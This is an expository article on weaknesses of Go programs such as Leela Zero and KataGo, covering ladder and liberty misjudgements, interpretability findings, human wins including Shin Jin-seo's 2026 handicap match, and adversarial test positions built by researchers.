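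*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later tested what such networks learn about ladders, using a method that did not rely on their choice of move. It froze the trained networks and attached a small new output that had to predict whether the chased stones would escape. This output could succeed only if the frozen part already contained the relevant information. On 166,500 test ladders, the results again indicated that AlphaZero-style programs have difficulty fully recognising ladders.

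Self-play can also push a program towards a fixed habit. Players in xela's thread noticed that Leela Zero tended to assume that ladders worked, while ELF OpenGo tended to assume that they failed. In the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, started by MikeKyle, one contributor blamed Leela Zero's habit partly on how the project tested new networks. The project stopped a test match early if the first results favoured one side strongly enough. Games decided by a ladder finish early, so quick wins counted for more than slow ones. This is one player's explanation and isn't based on measurement, but it would account for opposite habits in programs with nearly the same design.

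Opponents could exploit these errors by ordinary play. A contributor to MikeKyle's thread said it was very easy to lead Leela Zero into a bad ladder from a common corner invasion. Uberdude noted in *Elf OpenGo paper released* that, in matches between programs, ELF tended to lose short games through ladder blunders. Against the four professionals, ELF searched about 80,000 playouts per move and still had sudden drops in its estimated chances of winning, some connected with ladders, but the professionals never held on to the advantage.

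### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for the part of a 40-block Leela Zero network that detects a ladder breaker. The network's input includes no ready-made information about ladders. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid of numbers, one for each point of the board.

Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. On average, the policy gave the move that continues the ladder 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one. (The averages are of logarithms.) Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker, but overwrote some of its internal numbers with those from the other board. If this made the network respond as though the breaker were there, those numbers must carry the judgement. The measure of the effect was

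$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{clear}}}{\ell_{\text{broken}} - \ell_{\text{clear}}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability. The result is 0 if the change makes no difference and 100 per cent if it accounts for the whole gap.

Overwriting just channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent, enough to cut the ladder move's probability from about 40 per cent to about 6 per cent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent.

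This happens early in the network. In each block, information can travel at most two points in any direction, so in one of Du's examples a breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth block. Channel 118 differed between the two boards almost as soon as that was possible. Du concluded that the network uses simple heuristics and does not play out the ladder internally. A few other channels seemed to trace the ladder's path, but they had no causal effect on the judgement.

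Channel 118 doesn't recognise ladders, however. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no ladder, the channel's values hardly changed. It seems to register a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network have to determine whether that stone matters. Du could not fully trace how the channel forms, as a set of 154 earlier components recovered only 31.5 per cent of the ladder judgement. The network learned each of the four diagonal directions separately, and the detailed results cover only one, though two collaborators found similar indicators for the others.

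The study used no tree search, and its ladders were all simple ones with a single breaker. A rule that checks for a stone along a diagonal would do well on such boards. It would be less reliable where several stones lie near the path, or where a move in the ladder also threatens something else.

### Large groups that run short of liberties

Networks count the liberties of small groups well but have trouble with large groups that spread across the board in many branches. The network has to determine which stones are connected and count each empty point next to them only once, even if it touches several of the stones. A convolutional network passes this information along a few points at a time, while a simple routine can follow the connections and get an exact count.

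Players count how many moves the opponent would need to capture a group, which can be more than its number of liberties. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to connect a stone before it is safe to fill one of them. Training on game results favours a network that estimates this number, and the estimate can work for nearly every group in the training games even if the network hasn't learned a correct way to count. Users of Leela Zero found positions where it failed to recognise that a large group was in atari, or that a particular move would put it in atari.

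A program can miss a shortage of liberties late in a fairly normal game. A long group may have one eye and a second that depends on connecting a few stones at the right moment. The opponent fills the group's outside liberties one by one. These moves gain no territory, so playing elsewhere is correct at first. Then the opponent fills one more, and the group becomes so short of liberties that connecting the stones would put all of them in atari. The program needed to reply one move earlier. If the network overestimates the remaining liberties, its value stays high and its policy doesn't reflect the danger. The policy may also give the opponent's liberty-filling move very little probability, because such moves are usually worthless, and the search then puts off exploring the one line that would expose the error.

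David Wu tried giving the network the liberty counts directly. He informally observed that its blind spots about liberty shortages then seemed to disappear, although it could still overlook a clever local move or misjudge whether a group was alive. Rings of stones, which the cyclic attack uses, still cause KataGo trouble. The counts also didn't help much with ladders that had yet to be played out, because the groups in them are small and the difficulty is connecting the fight with a stone far away on the diagonal.

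### Repairs to the input and the training games

The original AlphaGo received information about ladders as input. DeepMind removed it for AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could learn top-level play without such help, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed that design. KataGo put it back, using ordinary code to read the ladders on the board. The code marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, both now and on the previous two turns, and moves that catch the opponent in one. Another part of the input marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties. Groups with four or more get no exact count, so the network still has to estimate the liberties in a longer capturing race.

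According to Wang and colleagues, the ladder input solved KataGo's ladder problem, and KataGo also has less trouble counting liberties. Wu measured the benefit for training by removing all the Go-specific inputs, along with two small rules about passing. After about two days of training, the program without them was 161 Elo points weaker, and the full version had needed 1.55 times less training to reach that lower rating. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the ladder input.

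Giving the network ladder information as an input can also discourage useful reading. Occasionally, chasing stones in a failing ladder is correct because the forcing moves help kill another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol won a famous game this way. Wu found that a network with ladder information was worse at such positions because the search explored a chase less when the input marked it as failing. He accepted this weakness because normal ladders are at least a hundred times as common.

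There is no comparable input for a complicated opening sequence. The Flying Dagger, a corner opening associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, branches into long fights in which one misjudged move can lose the corner. KataGo has an option to avoid this opening. Avoiding it protects a program in its own games but doesn't improve its judgement, so KataGo's training also added variations of the opening as starting positions.

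*Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, describes a more concentrated use of this method. KataGo trained on problem 120 of the classical collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which modern programs had all failed to solve. The training ran for a week on 28 graphics processors, with about 70 per cent of self-play games starting from positions in the problem. This gives the network experience that ordinary self-play rarely provides. But someone has to find the blind spot first, and learning one difficult position is little evidence that the network will handle another.

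### Whether search results reach the network

Bram Cohen, a programmer, argues in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that these failures come from a separation between the search, which handles tactics, and the network, which judges the position. A person can work out a local fight, conclude that a group is dead and then reassess the whole board. Cohen says that today's programs have no way to pass such a conclusion from the search to the network. He also argues that people can settle independent fights separately and add up the results, while a program has to search through the many ways of combining them.

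During training, the network learns from what the search finds, but during a game its parameters are fixed. If the search solves a ladder in one variation, the result raises or lowers the average values of the moves that led there. It doesn't change how the network evaluates the same ladder in another variation, where an unrelated stone is in a different place. Wu observed that the search may have to solve one ladder dozens or hundreds of times for this reason. Cohen describes the search as alpha-beta, an efficient form of minimax. This is wrong for KataGo, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

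According to KataGo's release notes, its search now recognises when different move orders lead to the same position and examines that position only once. This partly addresses Cohen's point about independent fights. If two fights each last five exchanges (a move and its answer), there are 252 ways to interleave them but only 36 different positions between exchanges. With three such fights, there are 756,756 orders and 216 positions. The number of positions still multiplies with each new fight, and a change elsewhere on the board makes them all new.

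Another feature, subtree value bias, does carry information between positions. When the search finds that the network's evaluations were too high or too low around a local pattern, it corrects its estimates for other positions with that pattern. So Cohen goes too far in saying that programs can't do this. But the patterns are too small to show that a group of forty stones is dead because of a stone on the other side of the board.

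In October 2025, KataGo version 1.16.4 added an experimental cache for people who use the program to study games. If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, then steps back, KataGo is now much more likely to find the move from the earlier position too. *Eval cache* (Wu, writing as lightvector, 2024) explained that the program stores its evaluation of each position that has had enough visits and uses it to guide later searches of the same position. KataGo loses these evaluations when it restarts. One user compared three quick passes through a game with and without the cache and found the bad moves slightly easier to pick out with it, but this was a single informal trial. The cache is off by default.

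KataGo's ladder input is the closest thing to the bridge that Cohen wants. Before the network evaluates each position, a separate routine reads the ladders to the end and gives it the result. This works because a ladder has a fixed form and leaves the players almost no choices. Nobody has written an equally simple routine for deciding whether a large group will survive.

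## Games in which people beat strong programs by ordinary play

Human wins over strong programs are useful evidence because most of the winners were trying to play good moves, so any mistakes the programs made in those games came in positions that ordinary play had produced. But a win can also come from a handicap, or from an error that nobody could reproduce.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

By 13 March 2016, Lee Sedol had lost the first three games of his five-game match against AlphaGo. In game 4 he played White on even terms. He took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large framework of black stones in the centre. AlphaGo would have won if most of the framework had become territory, so Lee had to break into it with only a few weak stones there to help him.

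Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone played between two of the opponent's. It threatened both to cut black stones apart and to rescue white stones nearby. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo's policy had given the move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. With KataGo's constants and a gap of 0.1 in value, a reply that unlikely would get its first playout only after about 845,000 playouts through the position. AlphaGo's constants were different, but its search had probably explored the wedge very little before Lee played it.

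AlphaGo's answer, move 79, was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70 per cent chance of winning at move 79, and that the figure collapsed only around move 87. The wedge's low probability is therefore only part of the explanation, because the program overestimated its chances for eight moves with the wedge already on the board. Later analysis with stronger programs indicated that the wedge should have failed against the right reply.

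AlphaGo then played the strangest moves of the match, which Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) describes as a series of elementary errors. From about move 87 to move 101, it made pointless threats, as programs typically do when they are behind, so these moves were a consequence of the earlier mistake. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Lee could have played the wedge against a human opponent, so this was a win by ordinary play. It was much harder to repeat. Lee said after the game that AlphaGo seemed weaker with Black and handled unexpected moves badly, but a player who knows this still has to find the next unexpected move. He lost game 5 two days later, although AlphaGo had overlooked a well-known capturing technique in a corner early on. That was a real local mistake too, but AlphaGo lost only points and had the rest of the game to recover them. In May 2017 a newer version beat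 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of their match.

### Lee against HanDol

Lee played his farewell match in December 2019 against HanDol, a program from the Korean company NHN. HanDol had already beaten five leading Korean professionals on even terms, including Shin Jin-seo. In game 1, Lee took two handicap stones but gave HanDol 7.5 points of komi. Two stones with half a point of komi are worth about 18.5 points, so the extra 7 points of komi reduced his head start to about 11.5.

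While HanDol was attacking some of Lee's stones, it overlooked that he could capture three important stones of its own. Lee did so with move 78, and HanDol resigned after move 92. Lee said afterwards that move 78 was obvious for a professional. This is the clearest case in the formal games of a program missing a local threat, because the capture was close by and large enough to decide the game, and a strong human saw it at once.

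The match rules adjusted the handicap after each result, so game 2 was even, and HanDol won it in 122 moves. NHN's team said it had little time to prepare HanDol for handicap games, which may be why the program misjudged a position in game 1. But Lee took two stones again in game 3, could not bring about a similar mistake, and lost after 181 moves.

### The terms of the match with KataGo

Shin played KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He received two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi. In *go lives*, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, compared this to Black playing, White passing and Black playing again before the contest begins. According to the broadcasts, Shin started 18.5 points ahead, with a 99 per cent chance of winning.

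The Go server Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. Morse said the organisers had left KataGo's mode for handicap games off.

Shin told Son, who covered the match from Seoul, that he chose two stones because he thought three would make him the favourite and an even game was hopeless. He had never beaten the program with two stones in practice. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), he put his chance of winning at about 10 per cent.

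### Game 1: a one-point mistake that worked

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. He hoped to be about 13 points ahead in the middle game, which he thought would be enough to get him to the endgame. KataGo's second stone approached his upper-right corner from three spaces away, where a person would normally come closer or extend along the side. Shin told Son that the move may have lost about a point, but that it made a month of preparation useless.

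Morse thought the approach looked like a move from KataGo's handicap mode and was very unlikely with that mode off, though KataGo's slight randomness means it could have played the move by chance. Shin took the move as a sign that the program was playing to exploit him. By Morse's account, this made Shin too defensive at first, then too aggressive when he tried to compensate.

The turning point was Shin's push at move 90. Yangcheng Evening News called it only a slight error, but after KataGo's reply Shin had to kill a white group in the centre to keep a chance of winning, and the group survived. KataGo took the lead shortly after move 100, then played on the second line at a vital point of Shin's lower-right corner and captured five stones. Shin tried a ko at the top of the board but resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind by the program's estimate and with almost two hours left on his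 clock.

### Game 2: a full corner and a cut

Two days later, KataGo invaded Shin's lower-right corner, and Shin chose a complicated variation that is one of the longest corner sequences in modern Go. It filled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reported that these moves took about five minutes. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) identified the sequence as the Flying Dagger, the opening that KataGo has an option to avoid.

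Shin had memorised the correct moves, largely by studying with KataGo. KataGo computes its moves afresh, and its search doesn't model an opponent who already knows the correct replies. By the end of the sequence, Shin still had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and much less of the board was left on which to make mistakes.

KataGo did gain points after that, and Shin's lead was down to about 6 points by the time the fight in the centre began. He could have connected his stones and waited, but he chose to cut a large white group in two and attack it. Segye Ilbo's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* gives the cut as move 160. Korea JoongAng Daily gives it as move 102, which conflicts with the other reports that the fight started after move 150.

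With the cut, Shin's estimated lead rose from 6 points to 8, but his winning chance fell from 99 to 98 per cent. This is possible because a fight makes the final score less certain. Suppose that before the cut the likely final margins follow a bell curve centred on 6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Shin then wins 99.2 per cent of the time. If the cut moves the centre to 8 but widens the standard deviation to 3.9, he wins 98 per cent. (The standard deviations are made up.)

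The rise of 2 points is a small sign that KataGo had overlooked something. A player's own move can't improve an estimate that is already based on the best play from both sides. So either the analysis had undervalued the cut until Shin played it, or KataGo's previous move was a mistake that the estimate did not yet reflect. Either way, the error was about 2 points, and KataGo was already losing.

Shin played a move that threatened to break a connection between white stones, and KataGo counterattacked from behind instead of connecting. Shin's winning chance dropped to 89 per cent, and he said later that for a while he thought he was losing. It recovered when he found the right sequence. KataGo complicated the centre again with moves 197 and 199, and Shin gave up three stones there to settle the position. Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026) treats this as the decisive choice.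 Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours.

He also told reporters that he had checked the clock before cutting and would not have cut if he had been short of time. The fast games that professionals usually play against programs don't leave time for this kind of decision.

### Game 3: no large fight

KataGo opened the last game differently, with a move Shin knew from practice. He had a familiar reply that usually led to similar games and good results, but he spent two minutes and 25 seconds on his first move and chose another point. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun (*2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*) that he wanted to take a new path that he did not know, even though KataGo would.

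The rest of the game followed Shin's original plan. He accepted a small, visible loss in a skirmish in the upper right in return for a simpler position. The commentator Park Jung-sang singled this out in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* as a strategy made for playing against a program. By about move 80, Shin had a large framework running from the top of the board into the centre. He turned it into territory, counted the score several times and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Reports disagree on whether his chance of winning ever fell below 99 per cent, but The Korea Times reported that it never fell below 95.

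### How many points KataGo recovered

If Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead, subtracting his final margin gives the number of points that KataGo gained on him.

| Game | Shin's final margin | Points KataGo recovered | Average per move by Shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.8 (estimate when he resigned) | 47.3 | 0.39 |
| 2 | +4.5 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 3 | +11.5 | 7 | 0.06 |

These are net figures. KataGo probably lost some points as well, so Shin may have lost more points through his own mistakes than the table shows. The starting value is also an estimate, though an error of a point or two wouldn't change much.

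KataGo outplayed Shin in all three games, including the two he won. If he had given up as many points in even games with fair komi, he would have lost one of those two by 14 points and the other by 7.

In game 2, Shin lost about 12.5 points before the cut, gained 2 with it and lost 3.5 afterwards. If he lost nothing during the memorised corner sequence, he lost those 12.5 points over the next hundred or so moves, at roughly 0.23 points for each move he made. At that rate, he would have lost another 6 points, more than his winning margin, if he had played 26 ordinary moves instead of the memorised ones. This rough calculation suggests that filling the corner may have saved the game. The cut drew more attention, but the fight it started didn't gain him points overall.

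In game 3 Shin lost points so slowly that it's hard to identify any single mistake. Morse said that at Shin's level even a one-point error is almost severe, and that people usually lose to programs through many errors of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Shin also deliberately gave up some of his lead to make the game simpler.

### Did Shin use a weakness?

Shin called KataGo too perfect and saw its tendency to avoid desperate risks when behind as a weakness. In NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」*, he also said that programs know so much that they sometimes avoid difficult positions, which is how KataGo lost the last game without a major fight.

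KataGo's search uses the same network for both sides, so it gives a low value to any trap that would fail against KataGo itself, even if most people would fall into it. A human player giving a two-stone handicap, by contrast, complicates the game on purpose, expecting the weaker player to make mistakes.

The handicap mode is meant to deal with this. Morse explained that KataGo trained for it by playing games in which one side had more playouts than the other. The stronger side learned to choose aggressive moves that an opponent with less search would struggle to refute. With the mode off, KataGo played as though Shin were its equal. Morse thought the mode would have made the fight in game 2 harder for Shin and might have won KataGo the game. He also said that people who ran KataGo at home with far more search found different moves in that fight, but he was reluctant to call the moves it played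 mistakes.

KataGo's avoidance of risky moves probably helped Shin, but it can only help a player who is already ahead. It doesn't produce a large mistake that an opponent can punish, and the 18.5-point lead came from the handicap. Game 1 also shows that KataGo can unintentionally unsettle a strong opponent, with a move that may have lost it a point.

The handicap explains Shin's two wins better, since in each game he lost fewer points than the handicap had given him. He did not need KataGo to miss a capture or misjudge whether a large group was alive, and the reports of the games describe no such error. Morse said that adversarial positions, the artificial ones that make KataGo misread a group, played no part in Shin's wins. Haoxing Du, who traced how Leela Zero judges ladders, also thought the wins did not seem to depend on such positions.

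Morse thought, however, that Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences of moves in all three games, and that KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions. If so, a top player might sometimes catch the program in a local fight. The evidence from the match is mixed, since Shin survived the fight in game 2 but lost game 1 after failing to kill a group in the centre. Morse also said that Shin, commenting on his own championship games, has sometimes rejected KataGo's recommended move as an error and given a better one.

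People may also leave some of KataGo's mistakes unpunished. Yangcheng Evening News observed that when a program ignores one of its unsettled groups, human opponents are almost certain that it has a good reply ready. They usually avoid the fight, and are usually right to. But if the program has misjudged the group, an opponent who avoids the fight will not find out. Human games could therefore contain more mistakes of this kind than the results suggest.

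### Could he do it again?

Shin told The Korea Times that he couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. Three games are too few to settle the matter, but his chance of winning each game under these conditions was probably well above the 10 per cent he had forecast. With a 10 per cent chance, he would win at least two out of three games only 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent of the time if his chance were 40 per cent.

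Earlier results came mostly from fast games. According to Morse, FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, wins about 90 per cent of its online games against professionals when it gives them two stones and each side has a minute per move. *Code Name* (xela, 2026) lists results from a public event that April, which show how much worse people can do when they have to hurry. Professionals had five minutes each, then three periods of 30 seconds. They lost the only game with three stones, on time, and won the only game with four. They won one of the three games with five stones and both games with six. The players and the program were different from those in Shin's match, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that his five hours explain much of his result.

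Shin's method seems repeatable. He won from two different openings, and neither win depended on KataGo repeating a particular error. He could try to fill the board early and simplify again, although KataGo might play a different opening or avoid the long sequence. Shin told NOWnews that he would consider keeping the two stones but giving KataGo another 2 or 3 points, which he expected to be very hard but not impossible. With the same moves and 3 fewer points, he would still have won game 2 by 1.5 points and game 3 by 8.5.

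The sponsors hope to hold the match every year. Morse expected that next time they might turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo compute during Shin's turns. If Shin then lost badly with two stones, that would suggest KataGo's earlier settings had helped him more than the point count implies.

### Even games

None of the reports on Shin's match mentions a person beating KataGo, or a current program of similar strength, by ordinary play in an even game. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin said before the match that this was currently impossible, and Chosun Online reported that no professional now expects to do it. The known even-game wins over current programs used ring-shaped groups, which are not ordinary play.

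The Japanese professional Cho Chikun beat the program DeepZenGo two games to one in November 2016, and Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting each beat it in March 2017. Yangcheng Evening News therefore wasn't quite right to call Lee's victory in 2016 the first and last human win over a program in a formal game, even leaving aside Lee's handicap win over HanDol. The games against DeepZenGo were even, but it was roughly as strong as a top professional, and today's programs are much stronger.

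Morse didn't really believe that Shin might now be close to KataGo, and called the idea absurd, but he considered an argument for it. The argument was that Shin lost only 7 points in game 3, about what Black gains by moving first, so the same play in an even game without komi would have been nearly level. But Shin lost those points while he was far ahead and could give some up to simplify the game. In an even game he would have no such lead, and KataGo would need to gain only half a point to win.

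According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo at 512 visits per move was about 650 Elo points stronger than the best human. At the 26,000 variations reported for Shin's match, the gap would grow to about 1,500 points, and the human would win roughly one even game in 6,000. This extrapolation could be far off, but it explains why a few dozen serious even games might produce no human win, whether or not the program has blind spots that a person could reach by ordinary play.

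Shin told Kyunghyang Shinmun that defending a lead would hardly work in an even game. He would have to go back to his natural, aggressive style and create complications, although he had lost game 1 by fighting in the centre.

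## Test positions in which programs answer a threat wrongly

Clear cases of a program failing to answer a threat are rare in games against people, because human opponents avoid fights they expect to lose and a position that the program misjudges may not come up for hundreds of games. Researchers can instead set up such positions directly. KataGo leaves a vital threat unanswered on a board built by Michael Dennis. In positions that a group led by Li-Cheng Lan made by altering game records, it may answer a minor threat while something much larger is at stake.

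### Michael Dennis's board

Dennis co-wrote the paper by Wang and colleagues, who credit his board with inspiring their project. Black's stones stand in separate columns, with a large white group to the right. If Black connects all the columns, they surround the white group, and Black can capture it and win. Two empty points lie between neighbouring black groups, and a black stone on either point connects them.

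Black moves first and can win by answering whenever White plays between two black groups, taking the other point to connect them. On any other turn, Black connects any pair that is still separate. White never gets both points of a gap, so all the black groups end up connected.

If Black plays elsewhere after one of these threats, White takes the second point as well and separates the two groups. This leaves a hole that Black can't repair in the wall around the white group, and the other connections no longer help capture that group. Black can answer twenty threats correctly and still lose by missing the next one. Nothing else on the board is worth as much, so Black never needs to weigh a threat against a move elsewhere.

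A human player can quickly see that every connection is certain, whatever order White plays in, because the two points in each gap are interchangeable. Tree search can't use that argument and has to look at particular sequences. If ten gaps remain and White threatens them one after another, there are 10! × 2<sup>10</sup> ways, about 3.7 billion, to choose the order of the gaps and the point to play in each. Even if the search merges sequences that lead to the same position, there are still 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 positions, counting only those between exchanges.

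When KataGo plays this position against itself, Black loses 40 per cent of the games. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the winning strategy is hard for KataGo because it requires a long sequence of moves without a single error. They compare it to cliff walking, a standard machine-learning exercise in which the learner walks along a cliff edge and any wrong step means a fall.

### How a small error rate adds up

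Suppose Black fails to answer each threat with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Over $n$ threats, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 2 per cent per threat and 25 threats, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40 per cent. The chance would be about the same with an error rate of 1 per cent over 51 threats, or 5 per cent over 10. These figures are only illustrative, since Wang and colleagues measured neither the error rate per threat nor the number of threats in a game. But they show that KataGo could answer nearly every threat correctly and still lose this often.

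White is also KataGo and may fail to punish a miss. If White took the second point only half the time, and Black repaired the gap whenever White didn't, Black's error rate would have to be about 4 per cent to produce the same losses over 25 threats.

The errors are probably not independent either. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tested language models on won positions in Chinese chess, uses the same kind of product to explain why a model can find a good move but fail to win. It also reports that errors in such a sequence are related and that wins concentrate on particular positions. KataGo may likewise handle most of the gaps on Dennis's board reliably and misjudge one or two arrangements badly. Boards with fewer gaps could test this. If the errors were independent, cutting the number of threats from 25 to 12 would reduce Black's losses to about 22 per cent.

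Unfamiliarity is another possible cause, because a board like this will almost never appear in self-play. Results from Chomp, a simpler game, suggest that it matters. Players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. On a square bar, the first player can win by leaving only one row and one column, of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's bites on the other arm. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 bars in which an AlphaZero program found a winning move every time it had one. On bars without such a simple rule, it matched perfect play only 60.9 per cent of the time at 9×10 and 47.4 per cent at 10×11. Its mistakes came early, and it played consistently well only when little of the bar was left.

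Self-play can teach a program to follow a simple winning rule without error, at least in a short game on a board it has trained on. KataGo probably has trouble with Dennis's board because the sequence is long and its training did not cover the position, both together.

### Stones that should change nothing

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started from positions in real game records. They borrowed the idea of an adversarial example from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misidentify a picture. Every change to a Go board is visible, so they looked for stones that a person would recognise as irrelevant.

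They added either one stone, with a pass to keep the same player to move, or one black and one white stone. To check that the change was harmless, they used an examiner, a 40-block KataGo network with 800 playouts per move. If $s$ is the original position, $s'$ the altered one and $V$ the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning, from 0 to 1, a valid change had to satisfy

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$$

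When they added two stones, each also had to be meaningless by itself, meaning that playing it changed the chance of winning no more than a pass would, within the same tolerance. In Go, they allowed added stones only in areas that already clearly belonged to one player, where people can quickly see that a stone usually wastes a turn.

The examiner used the same kind of network as the programs under test, so it could also misjudge positions. Lan and colleagues therefore had it evaluate each altered position a second time, after playing the move that had been best in the original, and kept the higher of the two estimates for the player to move. As a result, a program with a weaker search could fail on a position that the examiner judged correctly only because of the second evaluation.

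For a mistake to count, the program had to choose a good move in the original position, one with a chance of winning within 0.15 of the best move's. In the altered position, its move had to reduce the chance of winning by at least 0.5, for example from 90 to 40 per cent. The original move also had to remain good after the change, and the new move had to be bad in both positions. These conditions exclude cases where the extra stones changed the best move. A second version of the test was for wrong evaluations, where the program's estimate of the chance of winning was off by at least 0.5.

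### Finding the positions

A single game contained about 600,000 altered positions to test, even after Lan and colleagues removed unsuitable ones. Running an 800-playout search on each would have taken far too long, so they used two shortcuts.

The method worked backwards from the end of each game. A stone that would gain something at move 200 would probably also have gained something at move 199, when the area was no more settled, so the method could rule out many stones in earlier positions without checking them again.

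The other shortcut avoids most of the examiner's work. Suppose the network's estimate for the altered position, $v(s')$, is wrong by at least 0.5. The examiner's estimate may differ by at most 0.1 between the two positions, so

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

The examiner has already calculated $V(s)$, and $v(s')$ takes only one pass through the network. If the two differ by less than 0.4, the altered position can't qualify. This check removed more than 99 per cent of the candidates. When searching for wrong moves by KataGo's network, the method needed an average of about 128,000 network evaluations per game but only 666 runs of the examiner, making it 155 times faster than checking everything.

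### Saving four stones

One example comes from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game. Black is to move and can kill a large number of white stones by playing E1 on the bottom edge. KataGo found this move with 50 playouts. Lan and colleagues then added two meaningless stones, one at B19 on the top edge and one at P1, ten lines to the right of E1. KataGo switched to E11, which saves four black stones.

Saving four stones is worth about 8 points, plus any territory that depends on them, because Black keeps four points that White would otherwise get. Killing the white stones is worth much more, and amateur players can see that E1 is the right move. KataGo instead overreacted to a small local threat and missed the chance to attack, which would let an opponent rescue the white stones on the next turn.

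The order of the moves explains much of the mistake. When White's move at E3 is the latest in the record, KataGo's network finds E1 even without search. The added stones push E3 further back in the record. Urgent replies are usually close to the opponent's last move, so a network can do well in training by relying on that move's location. The altered record also implies that Black has already left E3 unanswered once. In self-play, a player who does this has normally searched the position and found something better, so the network may have learned to treat unanswered moves as less urgent.

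E1's policy was so low that 50 playouts were not enough to show that the move was good. When a search neglects a reply, this is usually why, and more playouts might have fixed the problem.

Lan and colleagues tried a fix that averaged the network's policy over two versions of the game record that put different moves last. For KataGo without search, the share of games in which one added stone could cause a losing move fell from 84 to 58 per cent. With up to two added stones, it fell only from 100 to 89 per cent, so move order explains only some of the failures.

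### How often the attack succeeded

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, another AlphaZero-style program. Their first five sets contained 99 games: AlphaGo Zero's self-play, AlphaGo Zero against the earlier AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Master against human champions, and finals of the LG Cup and the Asian TV Cup. A sixth set came from amateur games on the Fox Go server.

When the programs played without search, adding one or two stones could cause a wrong move in 92 to 97 per cent of games, depending on the program, and a wrong evaluation in 98 to 100 per cent. A single stone could make KataGo choose a wrong move in 70 per cent of games, and the other programs in 87 to 93 per cent. Even when a move counted as wrong only if it reduced the chance of winning by at least 0.9, the attack succeeded against KataGo's network in 48 per cent of games.

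They tested the effect of search only on KataGo, using 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. These are the shares of games in which the attack succeeded:

| Playouts | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones | Wrong evaluation, one stone | Wrong evaluation, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
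| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo with 50 playouts could be made to play a losing move in 58 per cent of these games. In the detailed results, the figure for losing moves is 68 per cent, and 58 per cent is the figure for wrong evaluations.

A very small search made the choice of move slightly easier to attack than no search. Husna and Müller cite a similar finding in chess endgames, where Leela Chess Zero's network sometimes suggested the correct move but a small search replaced it with a wrong one. However, KataGo became much harder to mislead with one stone as the search increased from 25 to 50 playouts.

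These percentages count every game that contained at least one bad position. With 50 playouts, Lan and colleagues had KataGo examine an average of about 90,000 positions per game and found a losing move in 13 of the 19 games, or roughly one success for every 130,000 positions. A search can therefore find such mistakes in most games, but a randomly chosen pair of irrelevant stones would hardly ever cause one.

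The attack was least successful on AlphaGo Master's games against human champions. Lan and colleagues suspected that the winner was too obvious in many of those positions. They tested this by generating games between a strong and a weaker version of KataGo. When the weaker side had only 5 playouts, no single added stone could make KataGo's network choose a losing move in any of the 20 games. The attack succeeded more often as the players became more evenly matched.

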